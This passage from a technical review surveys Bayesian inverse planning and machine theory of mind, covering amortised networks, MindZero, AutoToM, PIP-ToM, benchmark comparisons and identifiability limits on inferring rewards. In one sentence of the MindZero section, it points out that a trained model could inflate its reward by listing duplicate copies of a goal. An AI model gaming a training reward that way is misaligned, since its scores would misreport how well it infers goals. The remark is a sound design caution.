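The first term favours beliefs that explain what the person did. The second penalises beliefs that don't follow from the person's earlier beliefs and new information. This is variational inference, as in AVRIL, except that it uses the same network for every person and every moment.

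Using an eight-billion-parameter language model to read the text, the system correctly predicted 84 per cent of people's intermediate actions, each from four options, and 92 per cent of their final decisions about whether to evacuate. FLARE, which learns from labelled beliefs, scored 68 and 78 per cent. AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose and score hypotheses, scored 39 and 70 per cent. The final decision is a weak test, since always giving the more common answer would score 69 per cent, exactly what five of the six untrained language models scored.

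Stronger evidence is that, for most of the six beliefs, the inferred values followed people's own survey ratings more closely than the other methods' values did, although training never used those ratings. But the amortised part can be used only during training, because it needs the action as input, and the action is what the finished system has to predict. At run time, the system uses only the model of how beliefs change and lead to actions.

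### Learning from a planner's likelihoods

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, use a planner as the teacher. A small multimodal language model watches an agent and lists a few hypotheses about its goal, with a probability qᵢ for each. A planner then calculates how likely the actions would be under each hypothesis, and the model receives the reward

the sum, over listed hypotheses, of qᵢ × log(P(actions | hypothesis i) × P(hypothesis i)) − the sum of qᵢ × log qᵢ

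For a fixed list of goals, the reward is highest when the qᵢ are proportional to prior times likelihood, which is Bayes' rule restricted to the list. This maximum is the logarithm of the sum of prior times likelihood over the list, so listing the goals that best explain the actions also raises the reward. After one step left in the corridor, listing A and B at 0.88 and 0.12 gives a reward of −0.69, compared with −1.13 for listing them at 0.5 each and −0.82 for listing only A. The formula assumes that the hypotheses differ. Unless the program merges duplicates, a model could increase its reward by repeating a goal, since two copies of A at 0.5 each would give −0.13.

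The first test asked questions with two possible answers about someone carrying objects around a 10-by-10 grid. The cost is in trillions of arithmetic operations (TFLOPs) per question:

| System | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 37.7% | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 95.0% | 3.6 |
| AutoToM using Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.3% | 344.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.7% | not public |

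Based on the published settings, the network must answer roughly 65,000 questions, or 18 hours' worth at one per second, to save as much computation as its training used. Training went through 2,400 questions 20 times and generated 32 answers per question on each pass, or 1.5 million answers. Generating an answer takes about 3.6 TFLOPs and learning from it takes roughly three times as many more, so training took about 22 million TFLOPs, excluding the planner. The trained network then saves 341 TFLOPs per question compared with AutoToM.

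AutoToM is a weak baseline here, because its score of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The planner that scored the training answers could also have answered the questions by comparing two likelihoods on a small grid, probably with far less computation than any language model. The trained model's advantage over the planner is that it works from a picture, while the planner needs the exact position of every object and wall.

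Zhang and colleagues also tested the models as assistants. In the grid, the trained model made a simulated person 23 per cent faster, while the untrained ones hardly helped. But only the trained model's instructions included a hint that the person always picks up the nearer object first. In a simulated home, where a large language model replaced the planner during training, a trained Qwen3-4B gave a 19.1 per cent speedup, compared with 17.7 per cent for the much larger Gemini-3-Flash. The speedup fell to 10.3 per cent when the model could name only one hypothesis, and to 5.2 per cent without the second sum in the reward, which keeps the model from putting all its probability on one goal too early.

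Twelve students then did household tasks in the same simulator. They were 19.7 per cent faster with the trained model, 2.6 per cent faster with the untrained one and 23.4 per cent faster with Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between the trained model and Gemini was not statistically significant, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

### The amortisation gap

The proof that the best network outputs the true posterior assumes unlimited training data and a network that can represent any function. Real networks only approximate the posterior, and researchers call the error the amortisation gap.

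Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, using a problem small enough to solve exactly. A simulated player clicks on the branches of a tree to reveal payoffs, at a cost of 1 per click, and then picks a path. The observer must infer how many steps ahead the player plans (one, two or three) and how many payoffs the player can remember (two or five). These are properties of the player rather than goals, but the inference works the same way. The training used exact posteriors as targets, which should make learning easier than using one sampled answer per example.

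On trees five levels deep, exact inference picked the correct combination out of six 88 per cent of the time and gave it an average probability of 0.78, while the network picked it 46 per cent of the time and gave it an average of 0.44. The network's posteriors were too spread out, so an assistant that relied on them would wait longer than necessary before helping. Quadrupling the training data raised the network's accuracy across all the trees only from 34 to 41 per cent. The network could still serve the researchers' main purpose, because a separate output correctly ranked the trees by how much they would reveal about a player.

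Because of the hardness results, more training can't always eliminate the network's errors. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, any network of manageable size must get some inputs wrong when the agent can pursue many goals at once. The training objective also averages over simulated agents, so rare behaviour gets little weight. If an agent wastes its only key in one of a thousand simulated episodes, the network can get every such episode wrong and barely lower its score.

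### Unfamiliar behaviour and shortcuts

A network's prior comes from the agents in its training set. If a ToMnet trained on the α = 0.01 species observes an agent with α = 3 move left once, it will give another move left a probability of about 0.96, when the correct probability is 0.25. Rabinowitz and colleagues confirmed that their networks predicted other species less well than the ones they were trained on. An exact Bayesian observer with the wrong prior would make the same mistake, but its designer could correct it by changing α, while the network would need new simulations and more training.

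Networks can also predict well without modelling the agent's mind. In the pedestrian study, removing the belief output changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than one percentage point. The belief output was right about only 76 per cent of the places. Answering "open" every time would have scored at least 79 per cent, because a pedestrian believed at most five of the 24 places were closed. The output's F1 score for closed places, which combines the share of them it found with the share of its "closed" answers that were correct, was only 33 per cent. The network could evidently predict destinations from habits and the current path alone, so accurate destination predictions are weak evidence that it had inferred anyone's beliefs.

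A better test is to edit the belief and see whether the prediction changes as it should. When Doering and colleagues marked the true destination as closed, its predicted probability reliably fell. The probability of similar places rose on average, but not consistently from one walk to the next. Editing desires worked better. Giving a student on the way to class a desire for food moved the prediction towards places that serve food.

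Jha and colleagues found a clearer failure when they tested a ToMnet on simulated traffic at a junction. Its predictions got worse as the cars came closer together and the drivers had to consider one another. A driver honks on realising that someone else has not seen a car, and the ToMnet never predicted this correctly. Cars usually keep moving, so a network can score fairly well without learning anything about what the drivers know.

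### Letting a planner check the network

To fix this, the observer can use the network only to suggest goals. It draws a few goals from the network's distribution q, runs the planner on each, and corrects for the network's bias with importance weights, as open-ended SIPS does for its word suggestions. Each goal's weight is its prior times its likelihood, divided by its probability under q.

Suppose a badly trained network gives A a probability of 0.6 after one step left in the corridor, when the correct probability is 0.88. Ten draws from the network contain about six As and four Bs. Each A has a weight of 0.44 ÷ 0.6 = 0.73, and each B has a weight of 0.06 ÷ 0.4 = 0.15. The weights total 4.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so the corrected probability of A is 4.4 ÷ 5 = 0.88.

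A network can therefore be useful even if most of its draws are wrong. If 17 per cent of its draws are the true goal, ten draws include it 84 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for ten random guesses among 45 goals. Jha and colleagues matched the accuracy of exact inference with 6 hypotheses instead of 90 in the game with Alice and Bob, and with 9 instead of 72 in traffic. Random proposals did much worse with the same number of hypotheses, and so did ToMnet. The method still did better with four cars instead of three, and with an inattentive driver, although the networks had not trained on either situation.

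So the planner has 8 to 15 times less work. For the observer with 100 goals, checking seven would take about a third of a second instead of five seconds. This is still much slower than the network alone, and it doesn't help if planning for a single goal takes minutes. A few hypotheses may be enough to find the most likely answer but too few to give accurate probabilities. In both of Jha and colleagues' tests, the posterior kept getting closer to the exact one as they added hypotheses, even after accuracy had stopped improving.

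The method draws new hypotheses at every step instead of carrying old ones forward in a particle filter. The network's suggestions improve as it receives more actions, so hypotheses from the first few steps are usually worse than new ones. The drawback is that the planner has to go over the earlier actions again.

As in open-ended SIPS, the proposals may leave out the true goal. Drawing some of them from the prior reduces this risk by giving every goal a chance of being proposed. The planner's likelihoods also help detect a missing goal, which can't be done from the network's output alone. If the actions are very improbable under every proposed goal, the true one is probably missing.

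*NOPA* (2023) uses a simpler check in a home assistant. A network suggests goals from the initial and current states of the home, a planner predicts what the person would do next under each goal, and the assistant rejects the goals that don't fit what the person does. This is fast and easy to build, but a strict rejection rule can eliminate the true goal after one odd step, as can assuming that the person acts with perfect efficiency.

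Both versions need a planner, and nobody has a reliable one for ordinary video of people in kitchens. *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the planner with a second trained model. One video-language model generates possible intentions in plain words, such as "make coffee", and another picks the best of the top five. The system answered up to 80 per cent of questions about people's intentions correctly, about as well as humans did. But both models were trained on the same kind of video, so they may make the same mistakes, and the second model scores each intention without calculating what a person with that intention would do.

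## Language models as parts of Bayesian goal inference

Inverse planning usually needs a hand-written model of each environment. Language models can take over much of this work because they were trained on a lot of text about everyday settings such as kitchens. In the Bayesian calculation, a language model can write the model of the scene, propose the goals, and estimate how likely an action or a remark would be under each goal. Which of these jobs it does largely determines how many times the observer has to call it and what kind of mistakes to expect.

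### Writing the model of the scene

In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 instead of a programmer to write the planning model. The input is a description of a game show. For example, the gold trophy is behind two locked doors, the silver one is behind one door, and Alice has just picked up a key. Given two or three worked examples, GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code. Sentences about the layout become conditions on the map, and sentences about the rules become action definitions in PDDL, the planning language that SIPS uses. NIPE then generates maps that meet the conditions and runs inverse planning on them.

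NIPE rejects invalid code and retries the translation, but valid code can still describe the wrong game. In one test scenario, the gold and silver trophies are behind a green door, the bronze trophy is behind a red door, and a key opens only doors of a different colour. Alice picks up a red key, so she probably wants gold or silver. If the translated code instead makes keys open only doors of the same colour, the planner will infer that she wants bronze, and the posterior will not show that the translation was wrong.

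Forty-six people rated how likely each trophy was in a total of 18 scenarios. NIPE's answers matched their ratings better than the answers from the language models alone, including GPT-4.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to images. Its system, LIRAS, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the rules, decide which of the agent's mental states to model, and read each video frame one square at a time. An extended version of SIPS then infers goals, beliefs, preferences or the costs of actions. When Gemini was given the generated model and asked to make the inferences itself, its answers matched human judgments much less closely than LIRAS's did.

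The number of calls needed to write a scene model doesn't depend on how many goals the observer considers. Reading images can take much more computation. For example, twenty frames of a 10-by-10 grid contain 2,000 squares.

### Proposing the goals

The proposals in open-ended SIPS worked only for words, but a language model can suggest goals in almost any setting. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) asked GPT-4o for 20 hypotheses about a person's taste in restaurants. The person starts in a room from which they can see only the Chinese restaurant. They walk on until they see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turn back and eat at the Chinese one, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

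GPT-4o also estimated how likely each move was under each hypothesis, and a program applied Bayes' rule. This method gave the best explanation a probability of 48.4 per cent. GPT-4o gave it 1.2 per cent when asked directly and 11.9 per cent when prompted to reason step by step in one answer. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the Bayesian method correctly gave the same explanation only 0.3 per cent.

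As in open-ended SIPS, a language model's list of goals may leave out the true one. It can also contain goals that overlap, although Bayes' rule assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true. If the list is "make tea", "have a cup of tea", "make coffee" and "cook noodles", equal priors give tea a total prior probability of one half instead of one third. Importance weights could correct for the model suggesting some goals more often than others, but they are hard to calculate because the observer would have to add up the probabilities of all the ways the model could word the same goal. Gelpí and colleagues instead gave the 20 hypotheses equal priors, or asked GPT-4o for the priors.

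### Scoring what people say

The table-laying assistant of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues has to understand requests as well as actions. Their system, CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), assumes that the person plans for both themselves and the assistant, picks a few important actions from that plan, and puts them into words. The likelihood of a remark is then

P(remark | plan) = the sum, over possible commands, of P(command | plan) × P(remark | command)

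A command is a short piece of code, such as "hand over key 2, which is blue". The planner supplies the plans for each goal, and the language model supplies the last factor, the probability of the exact words used given the command. The researchers used base models, which have not been trained as chatbots, because their probabilities were more spread out.

A remark and an action can together settle what neither settles alone. Suppose the person says "Can you pass me the red key?" and steps left. Two gems, one on each side, need a red key, and a third gem, also on the left, needs a blue one. Let the remark be 100 times less likely for the blue-key gem, and let the step have the usual probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12:

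| Gem | After the remark only | After the step only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, red key | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Right, red key | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Left, blue key | 0.005 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

CLIPS updates its beliefs only on what the person does and says, not on its own actions. If it treated its own actions as part of the person's plan, standing still would make it favour goals the person can reach without help, so it would keep standing still.

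The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the maze of doors, keys and gems, with four possible gems. They compared it with 100 people, each of whom judged 15 problems, and with GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could process images:

| Observer | Probability of the true gem | Correlation with people's goal judgments | Correlation with people's choice of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
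| Remarks only | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| People | 0.67 | – | – |

When choosing how to help, CLIPS also picked the right action 97 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the average person. Assistants that took the instructions literally needed about one and a half times as many steps to reach the goal. In a simulated home with 6 to 12 possible goals, CLIPS gave the true one a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from remarks alone and 0.25 from actions alone.

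GPT-4V scored close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, but that result is from 2024 and used one answer per problem, based on a single image, so it is weak evidence about current models. The limits of CLIPS are more lasting, because it lists every goal, plan setting and command, which becomes impossible when there are too many.

### Scoring what people do

A language model can also replace the planner and estimate P(action | state, belief, goal) directly. The observer then doesn't need a list of rules for the kitchen, but it has to rely on the model's estimates of what people do there.

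Much of this work uses MMToM-QA, the benchmark of videos and text mentioned earlier. Each of its 134 videos shows a person looking for things in a simulated home and contains about 36 actions. Half of the 600 questions are about the person's goal and half about their beliefs, and each has two possible answers. People get 93 per cent right. The same researchers built BIP-ALM, which turns each answer into a hypothesis about the person's goal and belief, uses a language model to estimate the probability of the actions under each hypothesis, and picks the hypothesis that makes the actions more likely. A later system, LIMP, does something similar for two people who talk to each other. Its developers tested it on MuMA-ToM, a benchmark of 900 questions about what people believe, what they intend towards each other, and what they think the other person wants.

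BIP-ALM originally used small language models trained on simulated households. They knew how people in the simulator behave but had less general knowledge than large models. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, combined the two without having to retrain the large one:

P(action) ∝ P(action | large model) × P(action | small model after training) ÷ P(action | small model before training)

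The ratio measures how much training changed the small model's probability for an action, and the formula multiplies the large model's probability by that ratio. Suppose a person could open the fridge or walk to a cabinet, and the large model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training raised the small model's probability for the fridge from 0.3 to 0.6, and so lowered the cabinet's from 0.7 to 0.4, the fridge gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1 and the cabinet 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.7 = 0.29. Dividing the fridge's weight by the sum of the two gives a combined probability of 0.78 for opening the fridge.

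With language models of up to 405 billion parameters, the method scored 81.3 per cent on MMToM-QA, 4.6 points above the best earlier system. Without the training, increasing the model's size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised the score only from 65.2 to 69.4 per cent. The small model learned from 1,000 videos made with the same simulator as the test, so its corrections may not suit real homes. The ratio can also give rare actions too much weight. If training raises the probability of an action from 0.001 to 0.02, the formula multiplies that action's weight by 20, even if the small model was wrong about it.

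A language model's score also depends on wording, since longer sentences usually get lower probabilities. Much of this effect cancels in Bayes' rule, because the description of an observed action is the same under every goal.

### Choosing which mental states to model

BIP-ALM and LIMP rely on their designers to decide whether a question involves goals, beliefs or both. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, let the language model decide. Their system works as follows:

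1. Extract the events, actions and remarks from the story.
2. Build the simplest model that could answer the question, using only the latest moment.
3. Ask the language model for a few possible values of each hidden variable, and drop the implausible ones.
4. Ask it for each probability the model needs, such as the probability of an action given a belief and a goal, and combine them by Bayes' rule.
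5. If the answer is still uncertain, add another variable or an earlier moment and repeat.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowing. She starts to arrange them. AutoToM's first model leaves out this action and gives only moderate confidence that she thinks the roses are fresh. Adding the action raises that confidence because she would be unlikely to arrange roses she knew were damaged.

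To decide whether an addition is worthwhile, AutoToM calculates

score = −(entropy of the answer) − α × number of hidden variables

Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when one answer is certain. If a model with one hidden variable gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. If adding a second variable changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33. With α at 0.1, the score rises from −0.77 to −0.53, so AutoToM keeps the second variable.

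This rule favours confident answers, whether or not they are right. A mistaken model that assigns 99 per cent probability to a wrong answer has an entropy of 0.06 and will be chosen over a sound model that assigns 60 per cent to the right one. AutoToM has searched for a model that makes these probabilities extreme, so an assistant that needs to know when to wait should be careful with them.

Even so, AutoToM with GPT-4o answered an average of 80.9 per cent of questions correctly across five benchmarks, against 63.4 per cent for GPT-4o alone and 82.7 per cent for AutoToM with models specified by hand. Including every moment from the start made it slower and less accurate, because irrelevant events could skew its inferences. Zhang and colleagues also report that it sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misses an important variable, or gives inaccurate likelihoods when several hypotheses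 are alike.

### Counting the calls

Suppose an observer considers 20 goals and watches 10 actions. The number of calls depends on what the language model does:

| Use of the language model | Calls |
|---|---|
| Answer directly, once at the end | 1 |
| Answer directly after every action | 10 |
| Write the scene model, then leave the rest to a planner | 1, plus any retries |
| Propose goals once, then leave the rest to a planner | 1 |
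| Score every action under every goal | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| Do the same with four possible beliefs per goal | 20 × 4 × 10 = 800 |

At half a second each, 200 calls take 100 seconds if they run one after another. If the observer runs the 20 calls for each action at the same time, it can update its beliefs half a second after each action, although it still makes all 200 calls. It can also reduce the total by dropping unlikely goals. If it keeps only the five most likely goals after the third action, it makes 3 × 20 + 7 × 5 = 95 calls. AutoToM has a similar step, and without it used 53 per cent more text with about the same accuracy.

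Calls aren't all the same size. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers can use more computation in one call than a Bayesian method uses in many short ones. Zhang and colleagues, the developers of MindZero, measured this on MMToM-QA with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model:

| Method | Correct answers | Trillions of operations per question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 54.5% | 80 |
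| Direct answer after long reasoning | 54.0% | 2,663 |
| AutoToM | 67.5% | 390 |

AutoToM used about five times as much compute as answering directly. Long reasoning used seven times as much as AutoToM and didn't help. These questions have only two possible answers, so AutoToM would need more compute with 20 goals.

### Whether the structure still earns its cost

Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4V, so the Bayesian calculation has to justify itself against newer ones. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, made the most recent comparison, in October 2026, with a system called PIP-ToM. The table gives MMToM-QA scores from their paper for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and from the MindZero paper for the other models:

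| Language model | Direct answer | In AutoToM | In PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 83.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.2% | 80.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 76.5% | – |
| GPT-5.2 with long reasoning | 73.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.8% | – | 95.5% |

AutoToM's advantage has shrunk. It added 39 points to GPT-4o's score, but with GPT-5.2 it scored only three points, or 18 questions, more than GPT-5.2 alone with long reasoning. Small gaps between papers mean little, since AutoToM with GPT-4o scored 83.0 per cent in one evaluation and 75.5 per cent in its developers' own. BIP-ALM's scores differ even more. It scored 76.7 per cent in the AutoToM paper but 56.2 per cent when Liao and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, probably because it depended on a language model trained for the task.

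The Bayesian structure can also make answers worse. In the MindZero grid, where someone carries objects around, Gemini-3-Flash answered 68 per cent of questions correctly from a picture. Within AutoToM, which received the same scene as text with coordinates, it scored 47 per cent, no better than guessing. A planner can calculate the likelihood of a step on a grid exactly, so using a language model to estimate it gives up the main advantage of inverse planning. Training can remove the need for many calls to a language model. A MindZero model with three billion parameters scored 77.8 per cent on MMToM-QA in a single pass, close to the score of Gemini-3-Flash within AutoToM.

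PIP-ToM's larger gains come from controlling which evidence enters the calculation. It keeps a separate record of what each person saw, did, said and heard, and checks each candidate answer against the relevant person's record. It multiplies the language model's score for an answer by a factor above 1 if evidence in the record supports the answer and by a factor below 1 if evidence contradicts it. Irrelevant evidence leaves the score unchanged.

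Liao and colleagues tested the records with 50 stories in which someone moves an object, either in front of another person or without that person knowing. With GPT-4o and no separate records, PIP-ToM always gave the object's location correctly. But when the move was hidden, it correctly identified where the other person believed the object to be only 22 per cent of the time. In all 78 mistakes, it gave the object's real location instead. With the records, it scored 99 per cent. The errors came from giving the language model facts that the person in the story didn't have, which Bayes' rule can't correct for.

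PIP-ToM improves GPT-5.4's accuracy much more on questions about goals than on questions about beliefs. On MMToM-QA's belief questions, GPT-5.4 scored 98.0 per cent on its own and 99.7 per cent in PIP-ToM. On the goal questions, it scored 49.7 per cent on its own, about what guessing would give, and 91.3 per cent in PIP-ToM. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was right only 1.3 per cent of the time on goal questions where the person has just learned something new. Guessing would get half of these right, so the model must have been following a consistent but wrong rule. The rule may have been, for example, that people want whatever is in the place they have just searched.

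The improvement doesn't come from Bayes' rule alone. Removing the factors for support and contradiction lowered GPT-4o's score on goal questions from 90.3 to 70.5 per cent, about the same as in AutoToM. The factors and the rules for applying them were designed for these kinds of question, so they may work less well on others. GPT-5.4 gained less on the other benchmarks, rising from 85.5 to 94.6 per cent on MuMA-ToM and from 87.0 to 95.5 per cent on Hi-ToM, which asks what one person thinks another person thinks, up to four levels deep. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026, and direct answers are improving quickly. On MMToM-QA's belief questions, direct answers scored 55.7 per cent with GPT-4o and 98.0 per cent with GPT-5.4.

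Less of the evidence comes from live interaction. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had people build a block structure with a robot arm. The person and the robot each saw a different target view of the structure, and the robot had to infer which of four candidate views the person had. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, predicted what the person would do under each candidate and rated how well the predictions matched the person's moves. This method avoids solving a planning problem for every goal, but if each prediction and rating is a separate call, one update takes eight calls. The robot updated its beliefs only every second turn.

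The five participants finished in 5.2 steps on average with goal inference and 6.4 without it, and rated the robot's trustworthiness at 84.9 with it and 81.1 without it. With so few people, either difference could be due to chance. Both versions did far better than a robot trained in advance by reinforcement learning. Four of the five participants gave up when working with that robot.

An assistant also needs a reliable measure of confidence in its answer, which benchmarks with two choices don't test. Liao and colleagues point out that PIP-ToM's scores aren't necessarily calibrated probabilities. Suppose the language model scores two goals at 0.6 and 0.5, and the evidence gives factors of 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Multiplying each score by its factor gives the first goal a probability of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.25), or 0.78. The researchers also weakened or strengthened the factors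 by raising them to the power of 0.75 or 1.25, which changed the average accuracy by at most two points. In this example, the same change moves the probability to 0.73 or 0.83. A robot that acts only when the probability is at least 0.8 would wait at 0.73 and act at 0.83, although the first goal is more probable in both cases.

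## What a few observations can and cannot settle

An observer who saw one step left in the corridor would give goal A a probability of only 0.88, even with unlimited computing power. Exact inference already uses all the information in that step, so a faster algorithm would only reach the same answer sooner. To be more certain, the observer needs to see more actions, see more informative ones, or make stronger assumptions about the agent.

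### How evidence adds up

Each observed action multiplies the odds between two goals by the ratio of the action's likelihoods under those goals. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the observer can add up the evidence from each action. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

In the corridor, a wrong step costs the agent 2 extra moves, so each step gives 2β nats of evidence for the goal it approaches. An agent that wants A steps towards it with probability p and away from it with probability 1 − p. On average, a step therefore gives

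2β × (p − (1 − p)) nats in favour of A

| β | Probability of a step towards the goal | Average evidence per step | Average number of steps to reach a posterior of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.12 nats | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.46 nats | 8.7 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.52 nats | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 3.86 nats | 1.0 |

The observer needs about twelve times as many steps at β = 0.25 as at β = 1, because a less reliable agent steps toward its goal less often and each step is weaker evidence of what that goal is. When β is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of steps the observer needs.

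How much an observation reveals depends on the layout as well as the agent. If two goals lie in the same direction, every step towards them supports both equally at any β. A long list of goals also raises the amount of evidence needed. For example, a goal with a prior of 1 in 100 needs 4.6 nats of evidence to reach even odds.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Some questions about an agent's reward function stay open however long the observer watches. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* called this problem degeneracy. For example, if every reward is zero, every action is optimal, so a zero reward fits anything a perfect agent does. An agent that makes Boltzmann mistakes reveals more, because the rate at which it picks the worse action shows how much worse that action is. If all its rewards were zero, it would act at random, so an observer who sees it act otherwise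 can reject a zero reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains about the rewards of an agent that follows the soft Bellman backup, even after the observer has watched long enough to know the probability of every action in every state. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom. An 8-by-8 grid with five actions has 320 unknown rewards, and 64 degrees of freedom remain.

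Those free numbers are the values of the states. The observer can choose any value v for each state, and exactly one reward function will then reproduce the behaviour:

R(s, a) = (1 ÷ β) × log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × the expected value of v in the next state

The two-room example, with γ at 0.5, shows what this can mean. These two reward functions produce the same behaviour at every β:

| Room and action | Original reward | Alternative reward |
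|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 |
| Left, move | −1 | 1 |
| Right, stay | 2 | 0 |
| Right, move | −1 | −5 |

With the original rewards, the agent gets a positive reward for being in the right room. With the alternative rewards, it gets zero for staying there, a positive reward for entering and a negative reward for leaving. Potential shaping turns the first column into the second by giving each state a number Φ and adding γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. Φ is 4 for the right room and 0 for the left.

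*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that such ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. A robot that only has to imitate the agent in these two rooms can use either column. But a robot deciding whether to carry the agent into the right room and lock the door needs to know which column is correct, because staying there forever is worth 4 under the original rewards and 0 under the alternative.

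A change in the environment can distinguish the two reward functions. Suppose the door jams, and the reward for moving applies to any attempt to go through it. At β = 1, the agent in the left room tries the door with probability 0.27 under the original rewards and 0.73 under the alternative. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or under two suitable discount factors. Here, observing the agent with the door working and with it jammed would be enough. But the proof assumes that the observer knows every action probability exactly, which takes far more than a few observations.

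An observer that considers only the goals on a list avoids most of this ambiguity, because a reshaped reward function rarely matches another goal on the list.

### When the observer doesn't know how the agent plans

Those results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

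Suppose the agent in the corridor keeps stepping left. It may want A and plan with β = 1, or it may want B and plan with β = −1, which means it prefers worse actions to better ones. Both explanations give each step left a probability of 0.88. If the observer considers them equally likely at the start, they will remain equally likely however many steps it sees. Changing the corridor won't help either, because an agent that reliably does the opposite of what it should will do so everywhere.

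Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more natural example. Alice is playing poker and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. Either reward function would explain the call, even though the two are exact opposites.

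When several explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Starting from the true pair, a few extra lines of code can run the planner, record what the agent does, and define a new planner that always does the same thing, whatever the rewards. Paired with a reward of zero, this planner fits perfectly and is hardly any longer. A few more characters can reverse the sign of both the rewards and the planner, which gives an agent that wants the opposite and fails to get it. A preference for short programs therefore can't pick out the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the true pair is longer than empty pairs such as the one with zero reward, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is.

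A robot that knows only the agent's observed behaviour cannot rule out a large loss when it acts on the agent's behalf. For any policy it adopts, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

People still judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and that a machine needs such assumptions too. One candidate is that people usually move towards what they want. If the observer in the corridor gives this assumption a prior probability of 0.99, repeated steps left can raise the posterior for A to 0.99 but no higher, because the remaining doubt is about the assumption, which the steps don't test.

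This reply works well for someone walking to a fridge, because hardly anyone would suggest that they are trying to avoid it. It works less well for someone who plans to eat fruit but buys chocolate every afternoon, because some observers will see a preference for chocolate and others a lack of self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

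### Confident wrong answers

An observer whose assumptions are otherwise sensible can still be overconfident if it assumes the wrong β. Suppose the agent's true β is 0.25 and the observer assumes 2. An agent that wants A steps right 38 per cent of the time. After one such step, the correct posterior for B is 0.62, but this observer calculates 0.98. After 25 steps, it still favours the wrong goal in about one run in ten, and in those runs it gives that goal a probability of at least 0.98.

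An agent's random mistakes eventually cancel out, but systematic mistakes make the inference worse with every observation. Suppose an observer of the person who buys chocolate assumes β = 1 and compares the hypothesis that the person values chocolate 2 more than fruit with the reverse. Ten purchases give 20 nats of evidence, or odds of nearly 500 million to one, in favour of chocolate. If the purchases come from a bias that the observer's model leaves out, those odds don't show that the person values chocolate more.

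This kind of error also occurred in the maze of doors, keys and gems. Alanqary and colleagues found that when an agent wasted a key on its way to the red gem, a Boltzmann observer lowered the probability of that gem and favoured the yellow one, although the step was strong evidence for the red gem.

### Borrowing evidence from other people

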